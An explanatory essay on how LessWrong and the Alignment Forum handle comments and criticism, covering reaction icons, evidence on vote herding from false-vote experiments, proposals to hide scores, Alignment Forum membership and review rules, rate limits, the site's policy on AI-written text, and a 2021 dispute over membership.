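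Names also let an author decide whose criticism to take seriously. The developer who introduced reactions on LessWrong found praise from respected people more motivating than a high score, and negative reactions from people they didn't respect less hurtful than low karma. This may make authors more willing to keep posting. But an author may also discount a correct criticism because they don't know the person who made it, whereas an anonymous vote counts whoever cast it. Another user, who already checked their scores compulsively, expected criticism from named people to be harder to ignore than a number.

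### Whether icons replace comments

Some users valued LessWrong because people there wrote in full sentences, and feared that reactions would replace some of those comments. One of them guessed that an icon carried about five bits of information, which is close to the actual limit. Choosing one label from the present list of 63 conveys at most log₂ 63, or about six bits, as much as the answers to six yes-or-no questions. Selecting a passage adds some more, because the reader also chooses which words to mark. A short written objection can contain far more, including the reason for it.

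Another participant thought reactions could help or harm the site. They might replace good comments, and the site might decline as writing became rare. Or they might replace silence and bad-tempered remarks, and people who began by clicking might go on to write. Commenters who got no replies might also be encouraged to learn that somebody had read what they wrote. The participant could not tell which outcome was more likely and favoured a trial.

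The developers say they wanted reactions to take more effort than a downvote but less than a comment, partly because users so often complained about anonymous downvotes. The user who had received "I checked, it's False" and would have preferred a reply conceded that much depended on whether, without reactions, they would have got a reply or just an unexplained downvote. A developer replied that it was hard to tell how this had worked out, because votes, reactions and comments all vary a great deal for many other reasons. The developer also preferred people to react to a passage rather than a whole comment, since the author then at least knows which part they mean.

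The "Elaborate" reaction provides a little evidence about whether icons lead to writing. The maintainer recalled that it had never caused anyone to elaborate. One user suspected that authors didn't notice the request, because the site reported reactions in batches along with karma changes but announced written replies separately. If so, "Examples?" and "Why? / Citation?" may have the same weakness, and a critic who needs an answer from a researcher would do better to ask in a comment.

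During the trials the team said that it would track which reactions people used, and the maintainer later cited the results when pruning the list. "Elaborate" had been in the bottom third by use, and "Locally valid", the positive counterpart of "Locally invalid", had been among the least used. The team does not seem to have published the numbers behind these rankings, or the share of reactions that readers attach to single passages. Rana Dexsin's impression was that comments rarely had reactions both to the whole comment and to single passages. On the EA Forum, *Forum update 10 new features Oct 2023* (2023) reported that reactions to comments had become more popular in the two months since their launch, but this does not show whether people who clicked an icon would otherwise have written a reply.

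## Whether scores and reactions should be shown before the comment

An ordinary LessWrong comment shows the author's name in bold, then the karma, the agreement score, and finally the text. Inline reaction icons now appear in the margin beside the lines they refer to. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who used to work at Google DeepMind and posts as TurnTrout, objected to this layout in *lesswrong shows you social signals before the comment*, which seems to date from 2026. He argued that people who see other readers' verdicts first are less able to form their own, and that this makes karma a worse measure of a comment's real value.

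Researchers call this tendency to follow earlier ratings "herding". It could give the first few votes on a criticism too much influence. If the first reader casts a strong disagreement vote worth 6 points, the next reader sees −6 before reading the objection. If the number makes that reader a little less willing to agree, the final score partly counts the first reader's opinion twice.

Turner also found the reaction icons distracting. When he notices one, he wonders who left it, moves the pointer over it and starts thinking about the social implications instead of the argument. He thought the icons had probably produced too much agreement with his own comments. He made four main proposals:

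- Hide karma and agreement scores for the first hour after someone posts a comment. He expected this to help most.
- Move the name and both scores below the text by default, with a setting for people who prefer the old layout.
- On short comments, where a reader would see the bottom immediately, hide the name and scores until the comment has been on the screen for some seconds.
- Show reactions only when the reader reaches the end of the comment. The reader could then scroll back up and see which passages they refer to.

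As a more modest change, he suggested moving only the agreement score to the bottom.

### False votes on two news sites

Turner's main evidence came from an experiment on a news site. In *Social influence bias*, published in 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor described adding false votes to new comments. According to MIT News, the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments on a site similar to Reddit, which the researchers could not name for legal reasons. Observatório da Imprensa, a Brazilian site about the press, reports 4,049 false upvotes and 1,942 false downvotes. The other 95,000 or so comments were the control group. Because the researchers chose the comments at random, differences in comment quality between the groups could not explain a difference in later votes.

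A false upvote made the first person who viewed a comment 32 per cent more likely to upvote it. This increase is relative, so an upvote rate of 5 in 100 would rise to about 6.6 in 100. The effect accumulated, and comments given a false upvote finished with ratings 25 per cent higher on average than those in the control group.

False downvotes had no lasting effect on average. In his own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) explains that some people followed the negative vote while others corrected it, and the two responses cancelled out. The researchers found little sign that false votes attracted different kinds of voters. They did find that the same groups of users cast a different proportion of upvotes, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

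The site did not sort comments by popularity, so the herding came from seeing the rating, not from a better position on the page. Turner and *Meta*, an earlier LessWrong post about the experiment, both inferred that the bias would be worse on a site that does, such as LessWrong.

An experiment on Reddit, which does sort by score, only partly supports them. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, randomly gave 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. They recorded the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes. The table compares average final scores with those of the control groups.

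| What received the false vote | After a false upvote | After a false downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed site, not sorted by popularity | 25% higher | No significant change |
| Comments on Reddit | No significant change | 37% lower |
| Posts on Reddit | 11% higher | 5% lower |

The averages are unreliable because a few Reddit comments scored so much higher than the rest, and tests that compared the whole spread of scores did detect an effect of upvotes on comments. The harm from downvotes is still striking, and Glenski and Weninger thought this was probably because Reddit displays only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so one early downvote can push a comment out of sight. Readers can't correct an unfair vote on a comment they never see. LessWrong threads are much shorter, but the software collapses comments with low scores, which could have a similar effect.

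Reddit is therefore the better comparison for karma, which affects the order of comments and is shown beside them. The unnamed site is closer to LessWrong's agreement score, which readers can see but doesn't affect the order. If readers respond to agreement scores in the same way, early agreement will attract more agreement, while some people will try to correct early disagreement that seems unfair. But neither experiment tested a separate agreement score, and both added only one vote. Turner suspected that a large total such as +25 would sway readers more.

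Herding also varied by subject. On the unnamed site, Muchnik and colleagues found it in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, information technology, general news or "fun". A dispute about a proof may resemble the technology discussions, and one about an AI company's conduct may resemble the political ones. Matthew Jackson, an economist MIT News asked about the results, wondered whether herding depends on how subjective or emotional an issue is, but the experiment couldn't show whether it does.

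Neither experiment included labelled reactions. The nearest finding is that herding on the unnamed site depended on whether people were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies. Since reactions show names, a reader might follow a respected colleague's "Disagree" and ignore the same label from a stranger. A test with anonymous votes can't show how strong that effect would be.

The Reddit experiment also bears on the proposal to hide scores for an hour. The researchers delayed some of the false votes by up to an hour, and later votes on comments generally had weaker effects. An upvote delayed by an hour no longer had a clear effect on a comment, although the results for downvotes were less consistent. This suggests that early votes have the most influence on how a comment fares. But busy Reddit threads move quickly, and on a slower site most readers may arrive after the hour and see the scores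 anyway.

Some LessWrong users have noticed herding in themselves. In a 2012 chat, ksotala admitted to occasionally wanting to upvote something because others already had. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said social influence had little effect on their voting, but most people may not notice the effect, so readers' assurances that scores don't sway them are weak evidence.

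### Gwern's experiment on LessWrong

That chat led to the only LessWrong experiment of this kind that Turner cited. Another user, Grognor, had noticed that the first comment under high-scoring posts often began with "upvoted". These comments might have encouraged others to vote, or good posts might have attracted both the comments and the votes. *LW anchoring experiment* describes Gwern's attempt to find out which.

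After publishing each post, Gwern flipped a coin and used a second account to comment "Upvoted" if it came up heads or "Downvoted" if tails. Each comment gave a stock reason, such as "just enough math" or "not enough math". Gwern did not vote on the posts, although Turner mistakenly wrote in his summary that he did. To enlarge the sample, Gwern invited eight other frequent authors to follow the same procedure. He recorded each post's karma after a month. He ended the experiment early because he had lost interest and found it a burden.

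The final sample had 17 posts. The eight with a positive first comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with a negative one averaged about 21. Without one very popular post by Scott Alexander, the average for the positive group falls to 33. If the comments had made no difference, chance would have produced a result at least this strong about 11 per cent of the time, or 20 per cent without Alexander's post. Neither result is statistically significant by the usual 5 per cent standard.

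Turner concluded that the experiment counts against very strong herding but is compatible with a meaningful amount. This may overstate the evidence against very strong herding, because the positive group scored higher and the sample was too small to rule out a large effect. Gwern regarded the results as some evidence that the comments had influenced voters, and noted that with so few posts, only an extremely large effect could have been statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The experiment also tested how a comment affects votes on a post, not how a visible score affects votes on a comment.

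The experiment's result on criticism was clearer. The negative comments ended with about −6 karma on average, while the equally empty positive ones stayed close to zero. Gwern thought this showed that LessWrong was hostile to poorly argued criticism but not to fluffy praise. It also fits the suspicion, raised earlier over the site's posting limits, that readers hold critics to a higher standard than supporters.

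### Adding a second score

LessWrong shows an agreement score alongside the karma score, which might weaken the karma score's influence. *Beyond Likes* (Wu and Zhao, 2025) tested something similar with 496 American participants. Each person saw four questions on political or social topics, each with four real Reddit comments, and chose the comment they would most like to post.

The researchers gave every comment a "peer score" based on its Reddit votes and an "expert score" from 0 to 10. GPT-4o, a language model, assigned the expert score by judging how well the comment fitted ideas from positive psychology, such as kindness and constructive discussion. For each question, the researchers picked two popular comments with low expert scores and two unpopular comments with high expert scores. Each participant then answered one question with no scores visible, one with only the peer scores, one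 with only the expert scores and one with both.

| Scores visible | Share who preferred the expert's choice to the popular one |
|---|---|
| None | 67.2% |
| Peer score | 50.9% |
| Expert score | 83.5% |
| Both | 68.5% |

Showing only the peer score drew people towards popular comments. Adding the expert score cancelled this effect but did no more than that, since people who saw both scores chose much as they did when they saw neither. (The paper puts the gap between the second and fourth rows at 32.6 percentage points, but its own percentages give 17.6. The larger figure is the gap between the second and third rows.)

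This supports Turner's claim that popularity scores affect judgement, and it suggests that hiding all the scores could work as well as adding another. Its relevance to agreement votes is limited, though. Wu and Zhao chose comments whose two scores conflicted, and they told participants that the second score came from experts. An agreement score comes from the same readers as karma and, judging by the Effective Altruism Forum, usually agrees with it, so on most comments it would add to karma's influence. It could offset that influence where the two scores diverge, such as on a well-argued objection to a popular view. Participants in the study were also choosing something to post rather than voting on someone else's argument.

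### Why readers want scores first

The LessWrong developer Habryka objected to Turner's proposal mainly because people skip most of what they encounter. He reads perhaps a tenth of what he scrolls past, and is much more likely to read a comment with 35 karma than one with 2. He did not think it would be enough to hide the scores but still sort comments by them. The front page has to mix high-scoring and low-scoring posts to collect votes on the new ones, so a post's position there is a poor guide to its quality.

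Turner had anticipated this problem and suggested that readers skim the bottoms of comments and scroll up when they find a good score. Habryka thought this would be too much work with long comments, and in nested threads it can be hard to see where a comment ends. Turner then admitted that people might learn to look at the bottom first. He moved towards a compromise, with karma at the top and the vote buttons and agreement score at the bottom. People would still know that a comment was popular, but he hoped they would be less likely to agree with it for that reason.

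Habryka had considered similar designs. He wanted to keep the author's name at the top because he thought it might be the best single sign of quality, and because he reads a comment differently if its writer also wrote the post. He also wanted to keep karma next to agreement, because seeing the two together teaches users that LessWrong distinguishes approving of a comment from agreeing with it. When he tried repeating karma at the bottom, he found it disorienting and thought it would be worse for new users, though he wasn't sure the problem was unsolvable. His point about teaching is plausible, but nobody in the thread offered evidence that the position of the numbers affects how well users understand them.

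Another commenter said that Turner had not shown that social signals do more harm than good, since it is rational to give more weight to claims from a writer with a record of being right. Someone replied that readers who rely on such signals add nothing of their own when they vote, and their votes then mislead the next reader in the same way. That person suggested letting people vote only on comments whose scores they had not seen, or giving votes cast that way a different weight. Another user proposed giving them double weight.

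Both sides may be right, one about reading and the other about voting. A researcher with ten minutes to find the best objection to their paper needs the scores, but the scores are only worth using if people vote independently. Glenski and Weninger describe a study by Lerman and Hogg that found the same conflict: showing posts in random order produced the least biased ratings but also put many uninteresting posts in front of readers. One LessWrong user who hid the signals lost much of their motivation to read anything and reversed the setting after about a week.

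### Rescuing comments and attacking popular ones

Habryka also saw a use for early scores that Turner had overlooked. He often sees a comment or post that had the bad luck to annoy one of its first readers, and he gives it a strong upvote so that others will see it. He wouldn't normally upvote it so strongly, and he often withdraws the vote once other people have upvoted it. If the site hid early scores, he wouldn't know which contributions to upvote this way.

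Turner replied that a good comment should recover on its own once enough people have read it. He also wondered whether some of the downvotes were legitimate and Habryka just disagreed with the voters. But a comment can recover only if people keep seeing it, and the Reddit results suggest that one early downvote can do lasting damage on a site that sorts by score. Users of the unnamed site corrected false downvotes, which also supports Habryka, because they could see the ratings they were correcting.

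Habryka was mostly thinking of posts and "quick takes", short pieces that users publish outside any thread. He cared less about comments under posts, and said he might be "sold" on hiding their scores at first. This was a substantial concession, since most critique on LessWrong appears in comments. Someone else suggested collapsing a comment only after at least two people had downvoted it. That would prevent a single hostile reader from collapsing a critic's comment, even if scores stayed visible.

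High scores prompt some people to look for mistakes. One commenter is more motivated to find a serious flaw in a popular post because exposing it earns more status and karma. Another is more willing to put effort into rebutting a post with high karma or agreement because it is misleading more people. Experiments that measure only votes would miss this effect. A high score could attract more upvotes and also prompt someone to write the strongest objection in the thread. Hiding scores might therefore make votes more independent, but it might also reduce written criticism or spread it more evenly across popular and obscure claims.

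### What the site does now

When Turner wrote his post, LessWrong already had some features like those he wanted. Its front-page feed, which he had not used, displays karma and agreement below the text and shortens comments so the bottom is always easy to see. Keeping both scores together also avoids the separation that Habryka disliked. Elsewhere on the site, scores still appear above the comment text. Users can hide authors' names until they hover over them, and the karma at the top of a post is now a smaller number in the corner of the page. The team does not appear to have adopted the one-hour delay.

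Readers can also change the layout themselves. Turner published a list of browser filters that remove the scores from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and a commenter used AI to write a browser plugin in response to the post. These tools may help people who install them judge comments independently, but most votes will still come from readers who have seen the scores.

### A test of the effect

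One user asked why the team did not settle the matter with an A/B test, which shows different people different versions of a page. Someone replied that they had spent hundreds of hours on such tests and had "basically never learned anything useful", and that most people they knew in product design had had the same experience. When the team introduced reactions, it had also worried that the site had too few new posts and comments for a useful comparison.

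A test could work with few comments if it randomised what each reader sees. For each new comment a logged-in reader reached, the software would randomly show both scores, karma alone or neither. Any hidden scores would stay hidden until the reader had voted or moved on, and everyone would see the comments in the same order. The team could then compare how different readers voted on the same comment. If herding is strong, readers who see a high agreement score should agree more often than those who see none, and readers who see a low score should agree less often. The comparison would have to include people who didn't vote, because hiding the scores may change who reads the comment.

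The sample size needed depends on how often people vote. Suppose 5 per cent of readers upvote a comment when they can't see its score, and seeing a positive score raises that share to 6.6 per cent, the 32 per cent increase found in 2013. An experiment would need about 3,300 readings in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If only 1 per cent normally upvote, it would need about 17,600. The real numbers would be somewhat higher, because the same people would contribute many readings.

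Another user jokingly proposed a more direct measurement, which would add random noise to the displayed scores and give each voter a "sheep score" for how closely their votes followed the noise. This would be a good experiment without the public shaming. Because the noise is unrelated to a comment's quality, any link between it and later votes must come from the display. The team would need to tell users in advance that some scores would be slightly wrong.

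To find out whether hiding scores stops people from rescuing good comments, the team would also have to hide the scores of a randomly chosen half of comments from everyone for the first hour or day. It could then count how many comments in each half ended up collapsed, and ask reviewers who had not seen the scores which of those deserved better. It should also count the written objections each half received and report results for critical comments separately, since a delay that makes little difference to most comments could still help or harm those that challenge a popular view.

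## How a comment reaches the Alignment Forum

Votes alone can make a good objection prominent on LessWrong, but it will appear on the Alignment Forum only if its author has the right to publish there or someone approves it.

### Who may publish

According to the AI Alignment Forum's FAQ, members can post and comment without review, and they can promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong. Everyone else can either write on LessWrong, where a member or administrator may promote their work, or submit it on the Alignment Forum itself, where it enters a review queue.

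Non-members can post some replies without approval. The primary author of a post on the Alignment Forum can answer comments on it there, and someone whose comment has reached the forum can answer replies to that comment. In 2021 the software did not give co-authors the same right. After a co-author complained, a developer called this a bug and promised to fix it.

One member can promote an objection without the agreement of the researcher whose work it criticises. But in 2021 a member of the LessWrong team said that a few users did almost all of the promoting. One regular reader who could promote had occasionally promoted comments but never another person's post, and when unsure pressed a button that only suggested a post for the forum. Whether an outsider's comment was promoted therefore depended heavily on whether one of the few users who did most of the promoting read it.

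### One objection from three people

Suppose a researcher who is not an Alignment Forum member publishes a post on LessWrong about a way to detect deception in AI models, and a member promotes it to the Alignment Forum. The post reports 95 per cent accuracy, but some of the test examples were also in the training data, so the figure is too high. Three people notice this independently: a member, the post's author, and another non-member who has used LessWrong for some time.

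When a member comments on the Alignment Forum, the comment appears there immediately and also on LessWrong, and nobody has to approve it. Other members and the post's author can reply on the Alignment Forum, and anyone with an account can reply or vote on LessWrong.

The author can post the same correction just as quickly because it is on their own post. To point out the same mistake in someone else's post, they need approval like any other non-member. Their votes, like those of other non-members, don't affect Alignment Forum scores.

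An outsider can post an objection on LessWrong, where it appears at once and everyone, including Alignment Forum members, can vote and reply. Members and administrators can promote it to the Alignment Forum, but they have no deadline and don't have to explain why they passed it over. In 2021 a moderator said that relevant, high-quality comments usually reached the Alignment Forum within a day, and advised anyone still waiting after that to message the team, which would give a clear answer within 24 hours. One or two people a month did so.

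The outsider could also submit the comment on the Alignment Forum. According to the notice that the forum shows to non-members, the comment then enters the review queue and immediately appears on LessWrong, where the outsider can edit it and others can discuss it. Administrators decide within three days whether to accept it. If they reject it, they explain why in at least one sentence, and the comment stays on LessWrong. The confirmation message shown after submission, Bloom's *AF Non Member Submission Success*, adds that the outsider's profile page lists submissions still awaiting a decision.

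| Who objects | Where it appears at once | Wait for the Alignment Forum | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Both sites | None | Nobody |
| The post's non-member author | Both sites | None | Nobody |
| Outsider who comments on LessWrong | LessWrong | No stated limit | Any member or an administrator |
| Outsider who uses the review queue | LessWrong | Up to three days | An administrator |

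All three people have found the same error, but the outsider's comment may be missing for up to three days from the site where specialists are reading the post. By then, some specialists may have read the post and believed the 95 per cent figure.

Before deciding whether to accept a submission, administrators can look at how people on LessWrong have responded to it. According to the FAQ, for example, a submission that several members are already discussing there is probably a good fit. A member who replies to an outsider's objection on LessWrong may therefore help it reach the Alignment Forum, even if the reply disputes it. An objection that nobody answers lacks this advantage, even if it is sound.

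According to the FAQ, a contribution is suitable if its author would raise it at a research workshop or with a colleague in their lab. The FAQ also reports a survey of 34 early users, who rated kinds of content from 1 to 5 by how often they wanted to see them, with 4 meaning once every week or two. Informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions averaged 4.1, close to new theoretical research at 4.4 and new machine-learning research at 4.2. Typical forecasting of when advanced AI will arrive averaged 2.2. Much criticism of alignment research concerns methods and assumptions, so these users apparently wanted to read it. But they rated categories before the official launch, and the survey can't show how administrators treat an individual objection.

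### From the 2018 rules to the review queue

The Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a research site that began around 2015. According to the EA Forum's page on the Alignment Forum, a beta version was announced on 10 July 2018. During the beta, a few administrators invited members. Only those members could comment on the new site, but anyone could comment on the LessWrong copies of its posts.

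One of the Alignment Forum's core goals was to make it easier for new people to start technical alignment research, according to the official launch announcement of 29 October, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018). Newcomers were to do this mainly by reading introductory material and joining discussions on LessWrong. From the start, members could promote LessWrong content to the Alignment Forum, but non-members could not submit anything there directly. By 2021, a non-member who logged in saw a message saying that an administrator had to approve them before they could comment. The message did not mention that they could comment on the same post on LessWrong, so an academic who had followed a link to one paper's discussion could easily have concluded that there was no way to respond.

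The team introduced the review queue in August 2021, after a dispute about access to the forum. A moderator had been wary of queues because people who had used them elsewhere told the team they disliked putting hours into a piece and then waiting days for a response. The moderator also estimated that giving feedback on every submission would be a full-time job for two or three people. The new design publishes everything on LessWrong while the author waits, so even a rejected submission can get votes and replies. Administrators can also keep their explanations to one sentence.

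| | October 2018 | August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can publish without review | Members | Members |
| Whether non-members can submit on the Alignment Forum | No | Yes, through the review queue |
| Deadline for a decision | None | Three days |
| Explanation of a rejection | None promised | At least one sentence |
| Number of members | About 50–100 | About 50–100 |

The queue let an outsider ask for a decision by a certain date instead of waiting for someone to notice the comment. Outsiders still needed approval, and members kept the same privileges.

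One user suggested letting members review submissions, as experienced users do on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The moderator wanted the team to run the queue for a few months first, to understand the problems before asking volunteers to help.

### How someone becomes a member

The FAQ recommends writing a lot of good alignment material on LessWrong and taking part in discussions there. Administrators watch both sites and may offer membership to someone whose contributions regularly reach the Alignment Forum, but there is no karma threshold.

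Doing excellent alignment work professionally is not enough to become a member of the Alignment Forum. The team usually waits until several existing members are excited about a person's writing. According to the FAQ, this is because members also act as curators, since each can share other people's writing with the whole forum. A professional researcher whose work members have not noticed therefore has to use the same routes as a hobbyist to get a comment onto the forum.

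To make this judgement, one moderator planned to read through a person's comments on Alignment Forum posts and ask whether they were comments the moderator would reliably promote, or had already been promoting. The moderator found it hard to say what made a comment helpful or insightful.

An applicant who had just been approved asked why. The reply was that the moderator had gone through old applications before a blogging day at a research programme and accepted three or four people. The moderator listed three usual ways in:

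- writing good comments on LessWrong that someone then promotes
- having a name that the moderator recognises from good alignment work
- attending an event whose participants the team thinks should be members

A critic who has no reputation from papers published elsewhere and no invitation to such events has to get individual comments promoted before they can publish freely on the Alignment Forum.

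### What Alignment Forum karma does

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum keep separate karma for authors, posts and comments. Someone can earn a lot of karma on LessWrong by writing about economics or sleep and still have none on the Alignment Forum, where only members' votes count.

The separate score can make a promoted objection look very different on the two sites. Suppose that thirty non-members give an objection upvotes worth 1 point each. One member upvotes it and three downvote it, and each member's vote is worth 2 points on both scales. Leaving aside the author's own vote, the scores are:

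- on LessWrong, 30 + 2 − 6 = 26
- on the Alignment Forum, 2 − 6 = −4

A reader on LessWrong sees both numbers and may suspect that the objection has offended the specialists, or that they know something the other readers don't. A reader on the Alignment Forum sees only −4 and can't tell that the objection was popular elsewhere. If the members had liked the objection and the wider readership had not, Alignment Forum readers would not have seen the unfavourable votes.

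Members' votes decide a comment's score on the Alignment Forum, so specialists can judge technical work without a larger, less informed audience outvoting them. But when a comment objects to an assumption that most members share, the people most likely to reject it also decide its score.

### How many people use the forum

In August 2021 the FAQ put membership at about 50 to 100, the same range as in 2018. It also listed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments over nearly three years, or roughly two posts and nine comments a day. Since there were several hundred contributors and at most about 100 members, most contributors were not members. The moderator who explained the access rules that year also said that most people with posts on the forum were not members.

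These figures are five years old but are still in the FAQ. The team does not appear to have published a newer count of members, although the field has grown a great deal since. If membership is still near 100, a much smaller share of alignment researchers can publish without review than could in 2021.

There is also little evidence about how well the queue works. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs both sites, has not published how many submissions it receives, how many it accepts or how long authors wait. It listed the Alignment Forum among its projects in its appeal for 2026 funds. In September 2025 the confirmation message still included a promise of a decision within three days. Neither fact shows that administrators meet that deadline.

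In an undated comment, an Alignment Forum moderator described a "transition period" in which nobody was actively promoting content or adding members, and said that they would soon start doing both. When the team proposed the queue, it thought it had enough staff to handle the submissions but was ready to withdraw the change if it was wrong. The three-day promise is therefore best read as a stated policy, and an outsider with an urgent correction would be wise to message the team as well.

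### Getting a first comment onto LessWrong

The outsider in the example already had a working LessWrong account. LessWrong's moderators must approve a newcomer's first comment before anyone can promote it, although according to the Alignment Forum's notice, non-members' comments are published on LessWrong immediately. The approval requirement presumably also applies to a newcomer who submits through the Alignment Forum, since the sites share accounts.

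Moderators used to let many weak first contributions through and leave readers to vote them down. In 2023 they began rejecting more of them, usually with an explanation. Poor contributions made comment sections unpleasant even when the software had collapsed them, according to *[New] Rejected Content Section*, which announced a public log of these rejections. The log lets anyone check the moderators' decisions. People who disagree with a decision can message the team, raise it in the monthly open thread or write a post about it.

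Several of the standard reasons for rejection are particularly relevant to critics. Moderators may reject a post because it:

- covers AI at an introductory level
- ignores earlier discussion that most readers already know
- argues against a position without making clear who holds it
- depends on a basic misunderstanding of its subject, such as how language models work

For comments, moderators also consider whether the writer has understood the post and its background. These standards spare researchers from repeatedly answering the same elementary objections. They can also exclude someone who has found a real flaw but does not know the site's earlier arguments or vocabulary.

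In April 2023 a moderator estimated that the team was rejecting about nine comments a day from new users, while two or three a day met the standard, a rejection rate of roughly four in five. The estimate covered comments on all subjects over a couple of weeks, so the rate for criticism of alignment research may have been quite different. Rejected comments remain readable in the log, but few readers of the criticised post are likely to look there.

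### Text written with AI

Screening has become harder because some newcomers submit text that a language model wrote. A moderator has said that language models now direct people to post on LessWrong. Under the *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, which the team adopted in March 2025, first-time writers may not include any AI-written text in a submission. AI agents need a human co-author who has put substantial thought into the text and vouches for it. The only exception is for an agent with information that is not widely known and that it believes would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

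Established users originally had more freedom, provided they spent at least a minute checking every 50 words and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. Moderators enforced the guideline fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones. In March 2026 the team replaced it with a stricter rule, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Authors must now put AI-written text, or human text that an AI has substantially revised, in a labelled block. They may still use AI for research and light editing. The software automatically rejects any post that a detector scores too high for unlabelled AI text, whether the author is new or established.

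The rule applies to people whose LessWrong posts normally appear without review. Every Alignment Forum post is also a LessWrong post, so the detector probably checks Alignment Forum members' posts too. If so, members still don't need to ask an administrator before publishing, but the software may block a post.

The team argues mainly that readers treat a sentence as evidence of what its author thinks. If someone asks a critic why they are so sure a method will fail, the critic should not have to admit that a model wrote the sentence and that they aren't sure. Even when a model only edits a draft, it can add or remove qualifications without the writer noticing.

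Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the rule grouped very different practices together. He often dictates a full draft, has a model turn it into prose in his own style, and then edits the result. He said that labelling several of his widely read posts as AI-written would have been destructive, and that he would probably have broken the rule or published them elsewhere. Moderators replied that light editing of dictated text was acceptable, and that all four posts he had linked to scored zero on the detector. Nanda suggested letting authors state that they stood by every word as if they had written it themselves. A moderator did not trust people to judge this correctly, and said that even high-karma users often got it wrong.

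### Limits on further comments

The limit of three comments a day for users with less than 5 karma matters most once people start to reply. A newcomer who comments to object to an alignment post can answer only two replies that day. The limit also covers comments on a user's own posts, so a non-member with a new account could have trouble answering critics of their own work, at least on LessWrong.

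Raemon, who designed the limits and published them in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* in June 2023, expected most good writers to earn full access quickly. For those who don't, the software adds up the votes on their last 20 posts and comments, leaving out their votes for themselves. It also counts how many different people have downvoted those contributions. The list as of January 2025 included these limits on comments:

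| Karma from the last 20 contributions | Different downvoters required | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | None | Three comments a day |
| −1 or less | Three | One comment an hour |
| −5 or less | Four | One comment a day |
| −15 or less | Four | One comment every three days |

The published rules are not entirely consistent. According to a note, the team later restricted the escalating limits to users with negative total karma, but some entries in the list still set conditions for users with hundreds or thousands of points.

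The requirement for several downvoters protects critics less than it seems to. Suppose a newcomer's twelve comments have a combined score of −6, and four people have downvoted at least one of them. The newcomer can already comment only once a day. They then post a blunt but correct objection, and one reader with 25,000 karma strong-downvotes it, which subtracts 10 points. The combined score falls to −16, and the newcomer has to wait three days between comments. Only one person downvoted the objection, but the four earlier downvoters had already met the requirement.

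In the discussion under *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, Raemon acknowledged that people who write a lot collect downvoters even when most readers like their comments, so one strong downvote can push them over a threshold. He considered asking downvoters separately whether the person should comment less. A user replied that few voters would read enough of someone's history to answer fairly.

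Another user in that discussion had used AI to help criticise a very long post, defended doing so, and received downvotes. They had to wait seven days before they could describe this in the thread, and they believed one person had cast all the downvotes. A team member doubted this but agreed that such a harsh limit after a single exchange seemed "quite bad", and offered to discuss changing the thresholds.

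Moderators can also set limits by hand. In 2023 they restricted a user with almost 1,000 karma to one contribution a day. The user had earned that karma over nearly 900 comments, so the moderators inferred that most of the comments had not been very useful. They also faulted the user's criticisms of one post because they argued that a danger might not happen but gave no probability. The moderators described the limit as a warning and a chance to improve, and preferred it to a ban.

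## The 2021 dispute over who may become a member

Until August 2021, outsiders could not submit anything directly to the Alignment Forum, and the forum said little about what it expected of new members. Peter Hase (2021) complained about both in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. Hase was a doctoral student working on interpretability, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. Members, administrators and outsiders then argued at length about how closed the forum should be.

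### Three applications without a reply

Hase began writing a long review of interpretability research in August 2020. Owen Shen, already a member, joined him, and they finished it in April 2021. Hase applied for membership twice through the forum's website in 2020, adding more about his research the second time, and heard nothing. That December, Shen contacted a moderator he knew, who suggested posting the review on LessWrong so that the team could promote it. Hase and Shen declined, since Shen could publish it on the Alignment Forum himself. Hase then applied a third time and again got no reply.

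A week before publication, Shen wrote to a moderator again. Hase learned only then that people mostly became members by posting on LessWrong until the team noticed them. He estimated that about six months had passed since his first application. The moderator was willing to list Hase as a co-author and to promote any comments he made on the LessWrong copy. Hase still could not comment on the Alignment Forum copy, so Shen answered readers there and made the corrections.

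After the review came out, Shen asked whether it had changed anything. The moderator said it had not, and that Hase's posts would do just as well on LessWrong. Nobody on the team, it turned out, was responsible for admitting members. The moderator was reluctant to decide alone, was too busy to look into it for a few weeks, and suggested asking someone else. About two weeks later, Hase published his complaint.

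Hase wasn't greatly troubled about his own case, but he thought it unfair that he could reach the team only through a friend. One case can't show how often applicants got no reply. But Hase had relevant expertise, a co-author who was a member, and a finished review, so an applicant with none of these would probably have found out even less.

### What the administrators said had happened

The LessWrong developer Habryka replied for the administrators, apologising and explaining that the bug that affected co-authors had stopped Hase from answering comments. The reply appears on *All of Peter Hase's Comments + Replies*, the site's page of Hase's contributions.

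The team had never intended to answer the applications. It kept them to consult the next time it chose people to invite. The team warned on the form that the forum accepted very few new members, and recommended LessWrong instead. Hase had naturally expected a quick response after pressing a button marked "submit", and Habryka agreed that the team could have made it clearer that applicants should not expect one.

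Habryka also said Hase would probably have got a faster response through the chat button in the corner of the page. Hase had not realised it was a chat button, and Shen had switched it off years earlier and forgotten about it. Shen had used Facebook Messenger to contact someone who did little work on the Alignment Forum and who seems to have treated the requests as informal chat between friends.

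As for the standard itself, Habryka said that the team basically never invited anyone it did not trust a great deal, or anyone without a long record of good work on alignment. Hase found this both clearer and stricter than anything on the form. He asked for an acceptance rate or some examples of successful records, and whether his own record was good enough. (Someone had already made a similar request in *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, on the grounds that people would work towards the standard if they knew more about it.)

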